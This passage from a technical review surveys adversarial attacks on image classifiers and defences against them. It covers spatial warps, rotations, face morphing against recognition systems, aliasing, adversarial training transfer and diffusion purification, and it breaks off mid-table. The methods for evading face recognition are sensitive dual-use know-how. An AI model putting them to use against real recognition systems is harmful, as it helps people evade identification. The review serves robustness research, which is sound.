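The warped images fooled the defended networks far more often than the noisy ones, but the comparison has weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues appear to have made the images with undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones, so the figures measure attack transfer, and a direct attack might succeed more often. The noise had a fixed limit (8 levels on CIFAR-10) while the warp had only a penalty, so the two budgets were not matched. Adversarially trained networks also make more mistakes on clean images, which may account for much of noise's 14 to 23% success rate on CIFAR-10.

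Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 window before classification restored accuracy on warped CIFAR-10 images to only 45 to 50%, compared with about 70% for FGSM images and 80% for C&W images. When the attack's calculation included this averaging step, warping succeeded almost every time.

### Why a small warp is hard to see but large in every norm

Moving a pixel changes its value by roughly the displacement times the local slope in brightness. Across an edge of 150 levels, an L-infinity limit of 8 allows a shift of about a twentieth of a pixel. In a highly textured photograph, nearly every value changes, so L0 and L2 are also large, as they were for the striped picture shifted by one pixel.

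People are far less sensitive to position. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) found that viewers could reliably detect changes to natural photographs at a shift of 0.23 degrees of visual angle, a rotation of 3.6 degrees or an enlargement of 3%. On a monitor with 40 pixels per degree, that shift is about nine pixels. None of the six image-quality measures they tested, including SSIM, matched human thresholds for all the changes they studied.

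A smooth field makes use of this tolerance. If the displacement grows steadily from zero to two pixels over 100 pixels, it stretches that part of the picture by 2%, which is below the threshold for noticing enlargement. An edge at the far end still moves by two pixels, so the pixel values beside it change by the edge's full contrast. But the thresholds apply to changes to a whole picture, so a local warp that bends a window frame may be easier to spot.

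Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could see the warping. They showed 93 people pairs of photographs, one original and one warped, side by side for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one in 47% of 2,740 trials, give or take 2 points, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. At these settings the warps are very nearly invisible, though longer inspection might have revealed more.

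### Rotations and translations

An attacker doesn't need a separate displacement for every pixel. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used only three numbers, an angle θ and a shift (δu, δv). With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu
v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv

The attack rotates images by up to 30 degrees and shifts them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Many of these changes are easy to see, so the attack is stealthy only in the sense that a tilted photograph doesn't look suspicious. The black corners that rotation leaves may reveal the attack.

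The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary networks under different ways of choosing the horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle. The grid covers all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles.

| Choice of rotation and shift | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One at random | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
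| Worst of ten at random | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps from a random start were no more effective than a single random transformation. Trying ten random transformations was much more effective, and it requires no access to the network's weights.

Engstrom and colleagues explain this by plotting the loss against angle and shift, which shows many low peaks and, for digits, large flat areas as well. An attacker who follows the gradient climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if a much higher one lies ten degrees away. The angles that fool a network often form several separate ranges, which a grid can find because it doesn't depend on the slope between them. An attacker with only three parameters has few ways off a low peak, whereas one who adds noise has thousands of pixels to try changing. Mądry and colleagues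 found the opposite pattern for bounded noise, where gradient searches from many starting points reached similar losses. The number of parameters may also explain why gradients worked well for Xiao and colleagues, since a displacement field for even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 2,048.

Random guessing works because harmful settings are common. Engstrom and colleagues report that, for a significant share of images, 20% or more of the settings in the grid fool the network. If exactly 20% of settings work on an image, ten random guesses have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

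Cropping is not the main cause of the losses. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on pictures placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and the grid attack still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Adversarial training on L-infinity noise also gave almost no protection, leaving 6.0% on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of ten random transformations helped more, raising ImageNet accuracy under the grid attack from 31% to 53%. Adding a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of the input raised the best result to 56%.

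A recent attack does use gradients with few parameters. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) warp radar images of vehicles by moving nine control points (18 numbers) and smoothly interpolating the movement of the pixels in between. The point on the vehicle is allowed less movement than the eight around it. Single gradients proved unreliable, so each step averages the gradients of several warped copies and keeps part of the previous direction. The attack fooled eight undefended networks on 79% of images on average, against 73% for PGD. PGD usually comes close to 100% on undefended networks, which suggests that the noise attacks had a tight limit here. On an adversarially trained ResNet, the warping attack reached 63%, against 48% for PGD. The paper does not compare the attack with a random or grid search, so it is unclear how much the gradients contributed.

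### Morphing faces with Amora

Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Amora*, attack face recognition without any gradients. They build each displacement field from a dictionary that they learn from earlier successes, in three stages:

1. Query. They took 182 people's portraits and used StyleGAN, a generative network, to make each face smile by small degrees, producing 18,200 pictures. They sent these to the recognition system and kept those that it misidentified or recognised with a confidence below 0.6. A second network, FlowNet2, estimated the displacement field behind each successful smile. This gave about 10,000 pairs of face and field for each system.
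2. Learn. They joined each face to its field as one long list of numbers and applied principal component analysis, which finds a set of patterns whose weighted sums reproduce the lists. Each pattern has a face part and a field part.
3. Attack. They describe a new face as a weighted sum of the face parts, then apply the same weights to the field parts. If the face is 0.6 of one pattern minus 0.2 of another, so is its field.

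The method assumes that similar faces need similar morphs. It also needs thousands of answers from the target system, including confidence scores, so it would be harder to use against a service that limits queries or returns only names.

Wang and colleagues tested two recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, on more than 1,100 pictures of 120 people. They scaled each displacement field to a set strength, measured by its L2 norm. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, a strength of 2 corresponds to a typical displacement of less than a hundredth of a pixel, and a strength of 600 corresponds to about 2.7 pixels.

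| Strength | Success on VGG16 | Success on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 8% |
| 200 | 52% | 16% |
| 400 | 61% | 37% |
| 600 | 61% | 60% |

A shift of a hundredth of a pixel can hardly fool a network, so VGG16 probably failed on about a third of these faces before any morphing. From the weakest morphs to the strongest, the failure rate rises by 27 points on VGG16 and 58 on ResNet50, although Wang and colleagues conclude that VGG16 is the more vulnerable network.

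A second test, which included unaltered faces for comparison, measured how well the systems judged whether two pictures showed the same person. With the threshold set to accept one false match in a thousand, ResNet50 recognised 93.4% of genuine pairs when the faces were unaltered, 90.4% at a strength of 200 and 64.5% at 600. VGG16 fell from 94.7% to 82.7% at 600. Amora therefore reduces recognition substantially, but mostly at strengths that visibly change the face's shape.

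The evidence on visibility is thin. Wang and colleagues used similarity scores and no human raters. Among morphed faces with an SSIM of at least 0.95, they report that Amora succeeded against VGG16 37% of the time, compared with 3 to 5% for random displacement fields. But that is only slightly above VGG16's 34% error rate at negligible attack strength. When they grouped faces by their other score, cosine similarity, one of the random fields did slightly better than Amora in the most similar group (44% against 42%).

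They also report that about 90% of successful morphs transfer between the two networks. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where VGG16 failed on a third of the faces at low strengths and ResNet50 failed on almost none. The 90% rate may come mainly from the strongest morphs.

### Pooling, patches and resampling

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so moving an object should move the network's response with it. Pooling and strided layers interfere with this because they shrink the picture by keeping only some values. If a row of responses is 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9 and a layer keeps every second value, starting with the first, it passes on 0, 0, 0, but after a shift of one pixel it passes on 9, 9, 9. This effect is called aliasing, and averaging neighbouring values before discarding any reduces it. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image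 transformations?* (2018) found that one fixed, imperceptible change of position or size could fool the networks of its day 30% of the time.

Vision transformers cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each into a list of numbers. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that this amounts to a convolution that moves one patch width at a time. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes the contents of every patch, and the usual position codes, which mark where each patch sits, do not move with the picture.

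Larger training sets have not removed the problem. Shifman and Weiss (*Lost in Translation*, 2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop by one pixel. They counted the images for which at least one such shift changed the network's label or which other picture of the same class it ranked as most similar.

| Network | Label changes | Most similar picture changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 54% |
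| ConvNeXt-L | 6% | 34% |
| OpenCLIP | 15% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 7% | 38% |
| AFC, a network designed to avoid aliasing | 3% | 10% |

Displacement fields mostly move pixels by fractions of a pixel, which is harder to handle than whole-pixel shifts. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a layer that handles whole-pixel shifts consistently does the same for fractional ones only if it does not alias. Michaeli and Soudry's results are consistent with this. Their baseline transformer's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% when an attacker could choose any whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction. A version that adapts its sampling positions to the picture kept 81.3% under whole-pixel shifts but 78.2% under half-pixel ones. Their own design, which filters the signal around each operation that could alias, kept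 at least 81.1% in both cases, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

Patches are not always the main source of weakness to shifts. In the same study, a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the crop moved by up to six pixels, but it outperformed three more elaborate transformers under shifts of up to one pixel. All these tests moved the whole picture evenly, so they are only indirect evidence about uneven warps.

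Models that answer questions about pictures have the same sensitivity, and most of them also resize the picture first, which resamples every pixel. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, and 19% of images had at least one changed answer across the eight shifts. If the changes were independent, about 49% of images would have had one, so the instability is concentrated in certain images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates in the newer Qwen3-VL, 6% of answers and 17% of images, and no improvement in larger models. Shifts corrected wrong answers almost as often as they made right answers wrong (618 cases against 694), which suggests unstable answers more than lost information.

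The effect of optimised noise also depends on how it lines up with the patches. *SmoothShift* (2026) uses this as a defence. It smooths the picture, then shifts, rotates or rescales it so that the noise no longer lines up with the patch grid the attacker tuned it for.

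## Why adversarial training on bounded noise transfers poorly

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist a chosen set of perturbations, usually noise within a norm bound. Defence transfer means that the protection also works against perturbations outside that set. Noise training gives some protection against other image changes, but the amount varies widely, and stronger noise training can reduce it. Training on a broader or more relevant set of changes works better, though it often lowers accuracy on clean images.

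### Training on one perturbation and testing on others

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared five kinds of attack: three kinds of noise, with L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits, changes to the frequency values stored by JPEG compression, and elastic warps. They trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes, each model against one kind of attack up to one maximum size. They then tested every model against 32 attacks, covering six or seven sizes of each kind.

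Training against elastic warps transferred worst. When the warp size (the limit on each displacement before smoothing) was 4 pixels or more, it generally raised accuracy against large warps but lowered it against all the other attacks. Matching the sizes of the attacks differently would not change this result, because it depends only on whether accuracy rose or fell. Training on L2 noise worked better than training on the more popular L-infinity noise, giving slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against everything else.

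ImageNet-UA, the benchmark for which Kang and colleagues devised the UAR scale, measures this difference. It tests networks against six attacks they did not train on: L1 noise, JPEG changes, elastic warps, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with a striped texture. A UAR of 100 means a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained on that attack. Sizes in the table are in grey levels.

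| Training noise | Clean accuracy | UAR, L-infinity noise | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the L-infinity limit from 4 to 16 levels improved the score against L-infinity noise by 17 points but lowered the mean score on the other attacks by about 5. An engineer who tested only with L-infinity noise would therefore pick the network that is weaker against the other attacks on average.

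L2 training may have the advantage because an L2 limit allows large changes in a few places, the kind that blurs, warps and snowflakes make. In the earlier example, blurring a sharp edge over three pixels changed two columns of the picture by 50 levels each, an L2 size of about 1,830 levels. An L2 limit of 2,400 allows that blur, but an L-infinity limit of 16 does not. Kang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

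The mean score somewhat overstates how well noise training transfers, because it includes L1 noise and JPEG changes, which resemble the training noise. But L2 training also helped substantially against elastic warps, snow and Gabor noise, which look quite different from the training noise, although it did not help substantially against fog. These are all optimised attacks, so the scores do not measure how noise training affects accuracy in ordinary snow or fog. Even the best mean score, 50.7, is far below the scores from training directly on each attack, which are always above 80 and often above 90.

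Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, used a harder test that let the attacker apply either the training noise or another kind of change, whichever fooled the network on a given image. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training noise | Noise only | Noise or recolouring | Noise or warping |
|---|---|---|---|
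| L-infinity, 8/255 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 4.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 0.8 |

Recolouring added almost nothing, because noise could already fool the network on nearly every image where recolouring could. Noise training therefore does not fail against every non-additive attack. It failed almost completely against warping, even though it improved results on elastic warps in ImageNet-UA. Differences between the tests may explain this. The training noise was weaker here. Spread evenly, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels per value on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 6.2 for the limit of 2,400 on an ImageNet image. UAR also averages over six sizes of warp, some of them mild. The choice of images matters too. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, a network trained on L-infinity noise kept 34.3% accuracy when the attacker could also warp, compared with 49.6% under noise alone.

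### Motion blur against networks trained on noise

Guo and colleagues used their attack ABBA to make motion-blurred images with an ordinary Inception-v3, then tested the images on several defended networks. To allow a comparison within one design, they tested Inception-ResNet-v2 both in its ordinary form and after ensemble adversarial training, which uses noise made against several other networks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

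| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 46.4 | 9.5 |
| Noise, with random resizing (DIM) | 67.8 | 13.0 |
| Noise, with resizing and shifting (TI-DIM) | 69.2 | 37.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| ABBA | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| Separate kernel for every pixel | 65.8 | 68.0 |

Noise training greatly reduced the success of all three noise attacks but not of any of the blurs. ABBA fooled the defended model more often than the undefended one.

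At least one additive-noise attack, TI-DIM, does about as well as blur against defended networks. On an Inception-v3 with the same kind of training, TI-DIM succeeded on 46.9% of images and the blur attack ABBA on 46.6%. TI-DIM calculates its noise over many slightly shifted copies of the picture, so the noise depends less on the network used to produce it. MI-FGSM succeeded on only 20.5% of images, so comparing ABBA with MI-FGSM alone would exaggerate the advantage of blur.

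Guo and colleagues also tested a ResNet-152 trained on noise generated directly against it. ABBA succeeded on 65.6% of images, while seven noise attacks succeeded on 44.6% to 46.8%. The gap of about 20 points is hard to interpret because they do not say whether these rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The noise figures seem to consist mostly of such errors. The same seven attacks ranged from 7% to 37% on the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, so it would be surprising if they were almost equally effective here.

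The blur figures do not fit the reading that the ResNet-152 misclassified around 45% of clean photographs and that every row counted those errors. Defocusing only the main object fooled it on 11.1% of images, so the blur would have had to correct most of the errors. Guo and colleagues ran most of the noise attacks with other researchers' code, so the noise and blur rows may follow different counting rules. In that case, the real advantage of blur would be larger than 20 points. It is also odd that blurring only the background fooled the ResNet-152 on 45.5% of images but the defended Inception-v3 on 1.2%. The comparison within Inception-ResNet-v2 is better evidence that noise training fails to protect against blur, although it too measures only images made with another network.

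### A trade-off that no classifier can avoid

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some classification problems, robustness to one perturbation rules out robustness to another. Their example has two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of numbers:

- A strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

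With 10,000 weak features and α = 2, η is 0.02. Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their sum averages +200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore identifies the correct class about 98% of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.04 can change every weak feature by that amount and move their sum from 200 to −200, but the limit is far too small to flip the strong feature. An attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features only from 200 to 198. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists L-infinity noise and fails against L1 noise, while one that uses the sum does the opposite.

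Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier, however it combines the features, has an average error rate of at least 50% across these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

A similar theorem holds for L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. The features now form a grid, like pixels, and the strong feature varies a little around y. All the weak features follow the same distribution, so moving the picture matters only because it moves the strong feature. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, that feature has N = 49 possible positions, and a classifier that relies on it may fail to find it among the weak ones. Ignoring all 49 positions protects a classifier from movement but leaves it only weak features, which noise can override. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

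Real photographs are much more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the proof applies to them. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, training on noise of 4/255 gave an accuracy of 71.0% against that noise and about 9% against rotations and shifts. Training on rotations and shifts gave about 83% against those and 0% against noise. They then trained a network on both, using whichever attack raised the loss more on each image. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could choose either attack. Without any trade-off, it could have reached at most 71.0%, so combining the two defences lowered accuracy by about 5 points, a much smaller drop than in the simple model.

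An attacker can also combine noise with rotation and shift, for example by using half the permitted amount of each. This lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L-infinity with L1 noise did less harm, lowering another network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. A network trained to resist each of two attacks may therefore not withstand a blend of them, particularly when one of them moves pixels.

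Adversarial training can also transfer poorly because a network learns a defence suited to one particular bound. Most pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are black. In experiments on such pictures, a network trained on L-infinity noise of up to 0.3 learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3 in its first layer, so noise within the limit could not activate most of that layer's filters. Its accuracy against this noise was 91.4%. An L2 attack, which can concentrate the change on fewer pixels and push them past the threshold, reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

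Thresholding also hides the gradient, because raising a black pixel slightly has no effect until it crosses the threshold. The network therefore looked robust under PGD attacks with an L2 limit, and only gradient-free attacks exposed the weakness. When trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise together, the network learned to threshold its input again and kept an accuracy of only 52% under gradient-free attacks.

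### How noise and colour constrain the gradient

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, explain the conflict between noise and colour changes through the input gradient, written g here. Their argument is easiest to follow with L2 sizes:

1. Noise of a small size ε raises the loss by at most about ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Robustness to noise therefore calls for a short gradient.
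2. Slightly adjusting a colour setting, such as the hue, changes the pixels in a particular pattern. All combinations of these patterns form a set of colour directions, V. A colour change of size η raises the loss by at most about η times the length of the part of g that lies in V. Full robustness to small colour changes therefore calls for a gradient perpendicular to V.
3. The network must still react to whatever separates the classes. Let u be a direction in which the image changes in a way that matters for the label, and require ⟨g, u⟩ ≥ C for some fixed C.
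4. The shortest gradient that meets this requirement points along u and has length C/‖u‖. A gradient perpendicular to V can use only the part of u that lies outside V. If that part has length dist(u, V), the gradient must have a length of at least C/dist(u, V).

Since dist(u, V) is smaller than ‖u‖, removing the sensitivity to colour makes the shortest possible gradient longer, so noise can do more damage.

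For example, let V be the horizontal axis of a plane, u the arrow (3, 4) and C = 20. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement is (2.4, 3.2), with a length of 4. It still has a horizontal part of 2.4, so colour changes raise the loss. A gradient perpendicular to V must be vertical, and the shortest one that meets the requirement is (0, 5), with a length of 5. To a first approximation, colour changes then don't affect the loss, but the same amount of noise raises it by 25% more.

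The proof assumes that the loss is nearly linear for small changes, that the network must keep the same response C, and that u lies only partly in the colour directions. It also excludes the L1 and L-infinity norms, although the main noise attack in the experiments is bounded in L-infinity.

The theorem shows that a conflict exists under these assumptions, but not how large it is. If u is almost perpendicular to the colour directions, the conflict is negligible. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so if a colour attack had ten settings and u pointed in a random direction, avoiding V would typically lengthen the gradient by less than 0.2%. The real overlap is probably greater, because colour helps to identify many objects, but Xie and colleagues do not measure it. Colour attacks also make large changes, for which a linear approximation may be poor. The analysis gives a plausible reason for the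 conflict, but does not show that the conflict causes most of the accuracy lost in practice.

### Fine noise and smooth colour changes

Spatial frequency describes how quickly a pattern varies across a picture. Bounded noise often differs from one pixel to the next, so it has a large high-frequency part, while a colour filter changes wide areas together and has mostly low frequencies. Xie and colleagues compared five attacks: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, a colour filter called ACE, warping, and an attack that stays close to natural images. The five attacks formed separate groups when they plotted the frequency content of the perturbations, but most of the groups overlapped when they plotted the raw pixel changes.

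A network trained on noise could learn to give fine patterns less weight but stay sensitive to gradual changes in colour or brightness. This would fit the ImageNet-UA results, in which L2 training helped against several attacks with fine detail but not against fog. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Warping changes fine detail along edges, yet in tests by Dai and colleagues, noise training protected against it far less than against recolouring. The separate groups in the plot show only that software can tell the attacks apart.

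### Training on several perturbations at once

Joint adversarial training, which attacks each training image in several ways and trains on the results, improves transfer little when the attacks are similar kinds of noise. Kang and colleagues trained a network on L-infinity and L2 noise together. This took twice the computation of training on L2 noise alone and raised the mean score on the six other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

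Xie and colleagues combined two noise attacks with five colour attacks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Method | Clean images | L-infinity noise | ACE colour filter | Average of all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the losses | 73.5 | 7.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| MNG | 71.7 | 4.7 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
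| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

RAMP, which was designed to balance several noise norms, did as well against L-infinity noise as a network trained on that noise alone, but had almost no protection against the colour filter. MNG, which learns to generate noise for training, did better than RAMP against the colour filter but worse against L-infinity noise.

TaFD, the method of Xie and colleagues, separates the defences inside one network. A small classifier first predicts which group of attacks an image belongs to. At several points, the network then splits its internal signals by frequency and sends them through filters trained only for that group, so training on noise does not overwrite what the network has learned about colour. TaFD had the best average accuracy, but its accuracy against L-infinity noise was still 12 points below that of a network trained only on that noise.

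The balance between noise and colour also depends on the network and the mixture of attacks. On CIFAR-10, when five of the seven training attacks changed colour, MNG's accuracy was 1.7% against L-infinity noise and 60.2% against the colour filter. A second mixture, of two noise attacks, one colour attack, one warp and one attack that stays close to natural images, gave 39.9% against noise and 47.7% against colour. Switching the network to MobileViT with the original mixture gave 40.1% and 40.0%. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, the second mixture lowered MNG's accuracy from 4.7% to 0.3% against noise and from 30.3% to 7.1% against colour. MobileViT with the original mixture reached 19.1% and 13.9%. MNG's severe imbalance in the table therefore comes partly from the choice of network, not only from an unavoidable conflict between noise and colour.

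TaFD is not always best either. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-34, it averaged 12.2% across the seven attacks, compared with 14.1% for MNG.

TaFD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 depended more on keeping the defences for each group of attacks separate than on splitting the signals by frequency. Removing the frequency split but keeping the separate filters for each group lowered its average accuracy from 31.9% to 29.4%. More than half of that drop came from L2 noise, and accuracy against L-infinity noise rose slightly. Without any grouping of attacks, the average fell to 26.0%, close to the 25.6% from averaging the losses.

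An attacker who knows about the grouping can try to mislead the small classifier as well. When Xie and colleagues did this, the classifier often chose the wrong group, but the main network was no less accurate than under the standard attacks. They suggest that disguising a perturbation weakens it.

They ran the noise attacks for 100 steps but kept the colour attacks at their training settings, with 10 steps, so stronger colour attacks might do more damage. They also tested only one attack at a time. An image that combines noise with a colour change does not clearly belong to either group, and Tramèr and Boneh showed with mixed attacks that such combinations can be more effective than either change alone.

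### Training on a broader set of changes

A trainer can choose a set of perturbations broad enough to contain many attacks instead of listing them individually. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* introduced perceptual adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. Dai and colleagues added variation regularisation, which penalises the largest distance between the network's outputs for any two perturbed copies of a training image within the training limit.

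The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. None of the networks trained directly on the attacks listed. In the last column, the attacker can choose the best of four attacks for each image: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, warping and recolouring.

| LPIPS limit in training | Penalty | Clean images | L-infinity noise | Warping | Recolouring | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
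| 0.5 | No | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 |
| 1.0 | No | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 72.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 |

With the larger limit, the networks withstood warping far better than the noise-trained networks described earlier, but they misclassified more than a quarter of clean images. With the smaller limit and the penalty, the networks were nearly as accurate when the attacker could choose the most effective of four attacks, and much more accurate on clean images.

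This is good evidence that defence transfer is possible, although Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS limit used in training already includes a large share of the images that the other attacks can produce. Attacks that use LPIPS distance directly remained effective. At half the training limit, one of them reduced accuracy to 9.8% for the network trained at 1.0 without the penalty, and to 30.8% for the one trained with it.

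Adding the penalty to ordinary noise training also improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against an attacker who could use noise or warping from 0.8% to 34.4% with L2 training and from 4.4% to 18.6% with L-infinity training. Clean accuracy fell by 3 points with L2 training and by 10 with L-infinity training.

Dai and colleagues derived the penalty from a bound on the extra loss under a new attack. The extra loss is at most a constant times the variation, which is the largest difference between the network's outputs for two perturbed copies of an image, averaged over images. The trainer cannot measure the variation for an unknown attack, so the method assumes that reducing it within the training set also reduces it elsewhere. They prove a version of this assumption for linear models with different noise norms. For neural networks they have only experimental support, and they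 acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

Random changes to the training pictures can also help. AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered versions of each picture, raised a ResNet-50's mean ImageNet-UA score from 13.2 to 23.2 without using any attack. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 94.2% to 95.1%. L2 noise training reached a score of 50.7 but lost about 10 points of clean accuracy.

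### Training on the transformation itself

Engineers who know which change to expect can train on it. Guo and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet-v2 once on 1.1 million clean ImageNet pictures and once on 1.3 million pictures, 200,000 of them blurred by ABBA. On the motion-blur pictures of ImageNet-C, the first model had an error rate of 73.0% and the second 53.2%.

ImageNet-C contains ordinary blur, so training on adversarial blur evidently helped the network handle that too. The experiment does not show that the blur had to be optimised, because Guo and colleagues did not train a third network on the same number of pictures with ordinary motion blur. They also do not report the retrained network's accuracy under a new ABBA attack, which would show whether an attacker could find another harmful blur.

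*STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen et al., 2026) trains a face recognition system on changes such as slight ageing, a different expression or a turn of the head. Its attack, BoundStyle, represents a face as a list of numbers from which StyleGAN3, a generative network, can redraw it. With an L2 limit on the change to those numbers rather than to the pixels, the attack adjusts them until the recognition system no longer matches the new picture to another photograph of the same person.

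Adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every batch, so the attack must be fast. BoundStyle runs about 9.5 times as fast as DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this kind. For training, Shapira and colleagues used an even faster version with only a few steps. Their defence, StyleAT, fine-tunes a recognition network on clean faces, faces altered by BoundStyle, and altered faces with bounded noise added.

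StyleAT raised accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 28.6% compared with undefended networks, while defences designed for other attacks raised it by at most 6.0%. Accuracy against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training, rose by up to 46.3%. Some of that gain may come from training on noise rather than on changes in age or expression. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate also adds barely visible noise to its pictures, so they included noise in StyleAT's training. This did not measurably weaken the protection against BoundStyle, so a single network could learn both defences in this case.

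## Purifying or restoring an image before classifying it

An engineer can clean each image before classifying it instead of changing the classifier through adversarial training. Purification uses a generative model trained on ordinary images, while restoration uses a network trained to remove one kind of damage, such as blur or rain. The usual form of purification handles small added noise much better than blur or warping. Estimating how the attacker transformed the image improves purification against blur and warping, but the engineer then has to know which transformations to expect.

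### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, cleans an attacked image x′ in two steps before classification:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random Gaussian noise n, which gives √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise.
2. Run a diffusion model from that noise level back to zero. In each of many small steps, the model estimates which direction leads to a more probable picture, moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.

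If α is 0.9, the first step multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually store pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, so that standard deviation is about 40 grey levels, five times the common adversarial limit of 8.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones, whatever the attack, but their proof doesn't establish how much noise is enough. On CIFAR-10, the best amount was 0.075 for additive L-infinity attacks, 0.1 for additive L2 attacks and 0.15 for warping, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. The amount used against warping also reduced accuracy on clean images the most.

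### Why blur and warping survive

An adversarial pattern of 8 levels is hard to see under noise of 40 levels. It also doesn't resemble anything in an ordinary picture, so the denoiser tends to remove it along with the noise.

A moved edge, by contrast, is likely to survive denoising. In the earlier picture of a vertical edge, a one-pixel shift changes one column by 150 levels, nearly four times the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging over the column's 224 pixels reduces the noise to less than 3 levels, so the noisy picture still shows where the edge is. The shifted picture is also as probable as the original, so nothing favors moving the edge back.

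Blur removes fine detail, and the added noise hides more of it. The diffusion model can generate sharp detail that fits what remains, but it has no input indicating that the edges were once sharper. Soft edges are common in photographs, so the model may keep them. Adding enough noise to hide the soft edges would also hide much of the object's shape.

A gradual change in colour or brightness covers many pixels, so it also remains visible under the noise. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

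### Tests on unseen attacks

A purifier doesn't need training on any particular attack, so researchers often test it on "unseen threats". Nie and colleagues included warping in their test. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The limits were 8/255 for L-infinity noise and 1 for L2 noise.

| Defence | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
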